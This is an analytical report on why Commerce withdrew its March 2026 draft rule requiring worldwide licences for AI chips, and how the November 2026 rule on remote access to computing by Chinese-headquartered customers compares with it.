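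The main legal consequence of the withdrawal was that the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, because the March draft was also meant to rescind parts of it. In January, Commerce had told Congress's audit office, the GAO, that its 2025 announcement only began the process of rescinding the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, the GAO agreed that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce was acting as if it were not.

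GAO also decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company the Biden rule covered. GAO rejected Commerce's argument that the announcement only told the public how the department would use its discretion. If the March draft had taken effect, it would have given the government's policy a firmer legal basis. Its withdrawal left exporters relying on a press release that a later official could reverse.

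### Disagreement inside the administration

A senior White House official told Axios that President Trump opposed any approach that mirrored Biden's restrictions. A White House official also complained to Axios that the draft matched neither Trump's statements on export controls nor the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Another administration official described the draft more mildly, as an early set of ideas, and said that whatever the administration eventually did would follow the AI Action Plan.

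Yet Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, had agreed to send out a rule that at least one White House official considered contrary to the president's policy. Nobody has reported what Trump thought of the text, or whether he knew about it before the press did.

The dispute began before the draft. In July 2025, two industry sources told Semafor that the White House and Commerce were debating whether to replace the Biden rule at all (*Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, 2025). Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS thought that "the tech side" had the advantage at that point. Fudan University attributes the administration's preference for exports partly to David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, but cites no comment by Sacks on the draft.

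On the day of the withdrawal, a former official told Freifeld that the decision likely reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve AI supremacy and protect national security. This is an informed guess. Freifeld does not report that the former official had seen the agencies' comments or spoken to anyone who made the decision.

The timing favours this explanation and suggests that the objections went beyond details, since Commerce withdrew the draft one day after comments were due. Fudan University mentions press reports that several departments were proposing revisions, but revisions are a normal result of review, and BIS had up to 75 days left to make them. Officials who wanted to change only a threshold or a monitoring condition would have had little need to withdraw the whole rule. But they may have wanted to end the embarrassment of a leaked draft that resembled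 Biden's rule, and to continue the work privately.

The White House's objection is still a little surprising. Axios reports that Trump views chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some control over how much access other countries get, and the draft would have given the government that control. The dispute may therefore have been about whether to bargain with every country, or about writing the bargaining into a regulation.

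### Industry pressure

Chip companies had a motive to oppose the draft and had influenced the administration before. In April 2025, after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the White House paused a plan to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Two sources cited by Michigan Public (2025), a public radio station, said the plan had been in preparation for months and was ready to take effect that week. One of them said the pause came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres.

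That success didn't last. Semafor reports that Trump tightened the restrictions on the H20 later that spring, then assured Nvidia that the government would approve its shipments after all. The episode shows that Nvidia could make its case at the highest level, but that doing so did not settle policy for long.

No report on the March draft describes a comparable dinner, phone call or promise of investment, and the chip makers said almost nothing about the draft in public. The only documented industry criticism from the days before the withdrawal is the remark to Axios that the draft was "diffusion 2.0" and the complaint that it was too restrictive.

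The White House official's objection resembled that criticism, since both compared the draft to Biden's rule. Companies may have persuaded the White House, but the administration had been attacking the Biden rule in similar terms since May 2025 and could have objected to a similar draft without their influence. No one has reported who spoke to the White House between 26 February and 13 March, so the claim that industry pushback caused the withdrawal is an inference.

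### Trade talks with China and other countries

The administration had held back other technology restrictions to protect its talks with China. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that BIS had been told for months to avoid tough moves against Beijing (cited in Free Malaysia Today, *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal*, 2025). In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several measures before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for April. The measures included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres (The Standard, *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*).

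Commerce withdrew the draft while the two governments were preparing for that summit. Worldwide licensing could have annoyed Beijing by making it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips or rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia. In July 2025, Semafor argued that abandoning a replacement rule would leave Trump more room in the trade talks.

But Commerce sent the draft to OIRA on 26 February, two weeks after the report on the shelved measures, which Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) dates to 12 February. Whoever approved the submission evidently did not think the summit ruled it out. The shelved measures also openly targeted Chinese companies and products, while the draft would have changed little about direct sales to China. No report on the withdrawal cites a Chinese complaint or quotes an official linking it to the summit.

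The timing of the later November rule weakly supports this explanation. Under a trade agreement reached in Busan, the United States had suspended for one year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. According to the political news service Legis1, the suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026. BIS filed the November rule, which openly targets Chinese customers, a week after that date. The trade truce may have delayed new controls until then, but Morrison Foerster instead describes a background of worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress.

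There is even less evidence about talks with other countries. Requiring Japan or the European Union to seek American permission for chips could have disrupted trade negotiations with them, but it could equally have given American negotiators something to trade away. The existence of such talks therefore doesn't show whether officials would have wanted to keep the draft or withdraw it.

### A preference for individual deals

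Another possible explanation is that the administration preferred to settle large exports one deal at a time, as Trump's interest in using chips as leverage suggests. It had done so with the Gulf states, and it came to handle ordinary licences in a similar way. By April 2026 Kessler was personally examining nearly every application and telling companies to call him to get one approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

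The draft, however, would have created many more individual decisions. Eastland (2026) reports in Bloomberg's *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* that the draft gave BIS's licensing office a large role in reviewing exports case by case and made approval depend partly on agreements between governments. An official who liked the Gulf deals could have seen the draft as a way to make more of them.

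Such an official might still have disliked published thresholds, because a company that wanted 900 chips could expect a simple review and complain if it did not get one. Without the rule, officials had more freedom where exporters already needed licences, such as in Saudi Arabia, but less in France or Brazil, where they had no licence to withhold. A general preference for bargaining therefore only partly explains the withdrawal.

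On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, Commerce began a new phase of another programme by inviting proposals for the full-stack export packages described in the AI Action Plan. Applicants had 90 days from 1 April to submit them. Fudan University treats the programme and the draft as separate and parallel initiatives. This is more convincing than seeing the programme as a replacement for the draft, which the dates might suggest. Another part of Commerce runs the programme, a presidential order had called for it in July 2025, and it set no licence requirements.

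BIS may have lacked the staff to carry out the draft, but this is a poor explanation for a change of mind within 15 days, because BIS knew about its staff losses when it wrote the draft. Tom's Hardware reports that it had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff, and that turnover among those who write rules and handle licences was close to 20 per cent. The war with Iran fits the dates better, since it had occupied the bureau's senior officials since late February. They may have had little time to defend a disputed rule, but no source gives this as the reason. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described a "lack of policy direction" at BIS, which sounds more like an unresolved argument than a deliberate choice of deals over rules.

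### A merger with another rule

Commerce could also have withdrawn the draft for administrative reasons. BIS's regulatory agenda in 2025 listed two overlapping projects to replace the Biden rule, and an agency that combines two projects may withdraw one draft and continue the work under the other's number. BTW Media reports that the agenda later showed the March draft's project, RIN 0694-AJ90, as merged into a related one.

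This is the only published evidence of a merger. BTW Media does not say when it happened or name the related project, so officials may have merged the two after deciding to withdraw the draft. A merger also would not explain why they could not first finish a review that was only 15 days old. Officials could have given the press a merger as a harmless reason, but the one who spoke to Freifeld instead distanced the government from a "supposed rule". BIS may well have merged the projects, but the merger was more likely a way to continue the work than the reason for stopping the review.

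### Testimony and letters since the withdrawal

Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about his bureau's budget on 14 July 2026. His prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) covers penalties, tariffs and Chinese software in cars, but does not mention the draft. According to Legis1's summary of the hearing, members of both parties questioned him about chip sales to China, smuggled Blackwell chips and the lack of new names on the Entity List. The summary includes no explanation of the withdrawal. Three days later, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren complained that the promised replacement rule had not appeared after more than a year.

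The budget request hints that the bureau was prioritising enforcement by then. Kessler asked for 370 more positions in enforcement, which would more than double that unit, but only 38 in the licensing unit, for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement. The bureau would presumably have asked for more licensing staff if it had expected to license nearly every AI chip export in the world.

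## Which of the draft's ideas became law in November 2026?

Very few of the draft's ideas became law. The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, as the March draft would have, and it includes a threshold for computing power. But it requires licences for particular countries and customers instead of the whole world. Its official summary doesn't mention investment in the United States or software to stop buyers from linking their chips.

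### Two steps in the spring

On 16 March, Commerce called for full-stack export packages under the American AI Exports Program and offered priority in licence review to those it selected. Priority helps only buyers who need a licence. A Saudi company could hope to get its chips sooner by joining a package, but a French company could already buy them without a licence. Under the March draft, nearly every foreign buyer would have had a reason to want priority.

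On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for foreign units of Chinese companies still applied. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that companies had been unsure because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the more powerful chips to another part of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) presents the guidance as a response to this year-long confusion.

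The guidance did not restrict the renting of computing time abroad, which is the main subject of the November rule.

### Who wrote the November rule?

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff in the White House, had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely credit their own regulations to other parts of the government, and the wording may reflect the quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged that quarrel on 16 November, the day BIS filed the rule, according to ABC News.

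Shortly before the release, two people familiar with the process said the Commerce Department was finalising a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The affair put pressure on Commerce and may have affected when it released the rule. It can't explain the rule itself, because officials could hardly have written 132 pages in four days.

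The November rule came partly from White House staff, so it had support there before BIS released it. That may help explain why it succeeded where the March draft failed. BIS wrote the March draft, and at least one White House official objected to it.

The November rule has its own number in the government's register, 0694-AK50. According to BTW Media, BIS merged the March draft's project into another, unnamed one. The November rule could well come from that project, since it took over the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.

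### A limit on computing for Chinese companies

BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule keeps that position but narrows it by controlling the chips that a data centre uses to serve certain customers.

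An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or an embargoed country. These will mostly be Chinese companies. Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking about the data centre's customers. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

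The new control depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is. It can apply to a Norwegian-owned data centre in Norway that rents enough computing power to a company headquartered in Beijing. It does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Texas, because those chips never leave the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, but exporters already needed licences for those.

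A data centre can also come under the control after its chips have been imported. Suppose a Portuguese company imports 5,000 GB300-generation GPUs for European customers, and a year later agrees to rent 500 of them to a Chinese developer. It would need a licence for the change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original purchase. The firm adds that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered.

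At a TPP of 60,000 each, 200 GB300-generation GPUs total exactly 12 million. Two full racks (144 GPUs) are within the limit, but three (216 GPUs) exceed it.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit | Time for 10^26 operations at full 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 2.1 years |
| One GPU of the GB300 generation | 60,000 | 200 | 3.2 years |

A Chinese developer would therefore struggle to train a frontier model within the limit, but could still run finished models for many users. Oddly, the table also shows that a developer training with 8-bit numbers gets about 50 per cent more computing from the older chips, because TPP counts the newer GPU at its 4-bit speed.

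Whether an operator needs a licence can depend on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all such customers together. Wiley describes it as a limit on computing for "an entity" and Morrison Foerster as one for "companies". Suppose four unrelated Chinese companies each rent one 72-GPU rack in the same data centre. The operator needs a licence if officials add the racks together, for a total of 288 GPUs, but not if they count each company separately.

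BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But GPUs that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption will be hard to police unless operators can see what their customers run.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is less strict than that, because a Chinese company could still get permission to rent them. BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, whereas applications to ship the same GB300s to China face a presumption of denial.

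Another weakness may be that companies can avoid the definition by relocating. A company founded in China that moves its headquarters and parent company to a country without an embargo would seem to fall outside it, even if its engineers stay in Beijing.

### Dates and deadlines

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. ABC News, however, reported on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a 90-day delay.

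The 90 days are for data centres that were already providing more than the permitted amount of computing to such customers before publication. To continue, they must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Licence applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, so at that pace an operator that applied at once would have about four weeks to spare. Johnson reports that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to get licences, but the only relief Morrison Foerster describes for such sales is a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

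Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Since this is an interim final rule, companies have to comply while they argue about it.

### Licences for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s summary gives no minimum order size for the licence requirement covering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Malaysian research institute buying 800 GPUs and a Thai hospital buying eight both need a licence, unless one of BIS's existing exceptions covers the sale.

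The rule excludes American-owned buyers if the exporter reports the sale, so Microsoft can expand a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a BIS licence. The security argument for this is that American authorities can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But according to the summary, the exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so the control on remote access would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent 300 of its Malaysian GB300s to a Chinese developer.

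To add a country to the list, the Commerce Secretary must consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives governments outside the list a reason to investigate suspicious data centres on their own territory. The summary does not define tolerance, so a country with too few customs inspectors to prevent evasion could appear to tolerate it.

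The rule also covers chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are controlled data-centre chips, unless the designer has approved status or the factory overcomes the presumption in one of several ways. BIS has reduced the number of ways to overcome it when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made in third countries. Nothing similar appeared in press reports on the March draft.

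### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule removes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, several of its licence exceptions and the control on model weights. For an exporter to France, the regulations now match existing practice.

Morrison Foerster points out that two parts of the Biden rule survive. They are the licence exception for chips used in product development and manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the rule on foreign-made chips. Under the latter, American controls can apply to chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. Without that scope, the new control on remote access would be much weaker, because many of the chips it targets are made in Taiwan.

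BIS describes the AI Diffusion Rule as "never enforced", which is true of its new requirements but not of the older controls it had absorbed. The November rule makes those older controls separate from the AI Diffusion Rule again.

### The March draft and the November rule compared

The entries for the draft come from press reports, and those for the November rule from BIS's summary and the law firms' accounts.

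| | March draft | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where buyers need a licence | Nearly everywhere | Country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and five added countries |
| Buyers elsewhere | Licence or conditional exemption | No licence, unless they have a parent company in an embargoed country or Macau, or serve such companies above the limit |
| Role of computing power | Sets how strict the review is, at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | Sets whether a data centre may serve certain customers without a licence, at 12 million TPP |
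| American companies abroad | No special route reported | Excluded from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale |
| Foreign governments | Security assurances before large sales | Possible penalties for tolerating evasion |
| Investment in the United States | Expected for the largest purchases, perhaps with security guarantees as an alternative | None mentioned |
| Linking chips | Software to prevent it, as a condition for exempting small purchases | No ban mentioned, but linked data centres count as one |
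| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinds portions | Rescinds most of it |

The draft's top threshold reportedly counted the chips that one company owned in one country, while the November rule counts the computing power that certain customers can use, however many chips the owner has. The November limit is also exactly a thousandth of the draft's top threshold, which was 200,000 GB300s, or 12 billion TPP. No source suggests that BIS derived one figure from the other, and the exact ratio is probably a coincidence of round numbers.

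BIS set the new threshold in total processing performance (TPP), so a faster chip counts for more towards it. It was unclear from reports on the draft whether its thresholds would also account for chip performance.

Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes an anti-clustering condition. Going by those accounts, a Malaysian company that gets a licence for 5,000 GPUs may connect them however it likes. The way officials count computing power slightly resembles the idea, because they add up what an operator provides across "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them.

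An operator that rents 150 GB300-generation GPUs to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites would have a total of 450 and need a licence. If it separated the sites, each would be below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves such customers. The rule therefore gives operators a reason to keep small groups of chips apart, which was probably also the purpose of the draft's software. But that reason exists only for chips that serve companies from embargoed countries or Macau, and the rule relies on the operator's account of its own network.

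The text of the November rule also omits the draft's investment condition. Officials could still press for investment when they receive a large licence application from Brazil or Indonesia, as they did with the Emirates, and the rule adds five countries where they could do this. They lack this leverage over ordinary buyers in Germany or Japan, who don't need a licence.

For the cloud company in the earlier example, which wants 60,000 GB300-generation GPUs, the effect depends on where it builds. A French company building in France would have needed preclearance and a licence under the draft, but under the November rule it needs neither as long as it stays within the limit for Chinese customers. A Malaysian company building in Malaysia needs a licence under the November rule, as it would have under the draft. The draft would have applied the same tiers to it as to its French competitor, whereas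 the November rule puts it at a disadvantage to French companies in France and American companies in Malaysia.

### Early objections

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and that analysts warn of slower growth. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, did not contest the rule and told operators on 18 November that they should comply.

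It was less clear exactly what they had to comply with. Johari's ministry asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect the next day, regardless of whether the ministry had received them. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for clearer guidance and more support for companies. The request is reasonable, because even American lawyers describe the basic limit in different terms.

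Singapore's government was more concerned about its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that pointed to the country's "strong rule of law" and said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions* (Ng, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. That would fit a system in which BIS vets a company once and then lets it buy freely. The five-country requirement already works somewhat like this for American companies, but it is based on nationality, so a Singaporean company cannot qualify however well run it is.

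Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, suggests that the crackdown could "snuff out" South-East Asia's data centre boom. This seems too strong for American-owned projects, which need no licence to expand. The danger is greater for local operators that built for Chinese tenants. They may lose their main customers in February and then have to ask BIS for permission to buy chips for new tenants.

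The law firm Morrison Foerster has a different complaint and considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects "contestable" where Chinese companies had remote access. If officials now treated renting out GPUs in 2024 as a violation, an operator could reasonably object, citing BIS's own advice that cloud computing was outside the export rules.

Congress could give the control a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access by statute, according to ABC News. Lawler argued that physical export controls did not cover such access, which matched BIS's position for most of the previous 17 years. If the bill became law, operators would find it harder to argue that BIS had overstepped its powers, though they could still dispute how BIS treats contracts signed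 before the rule.
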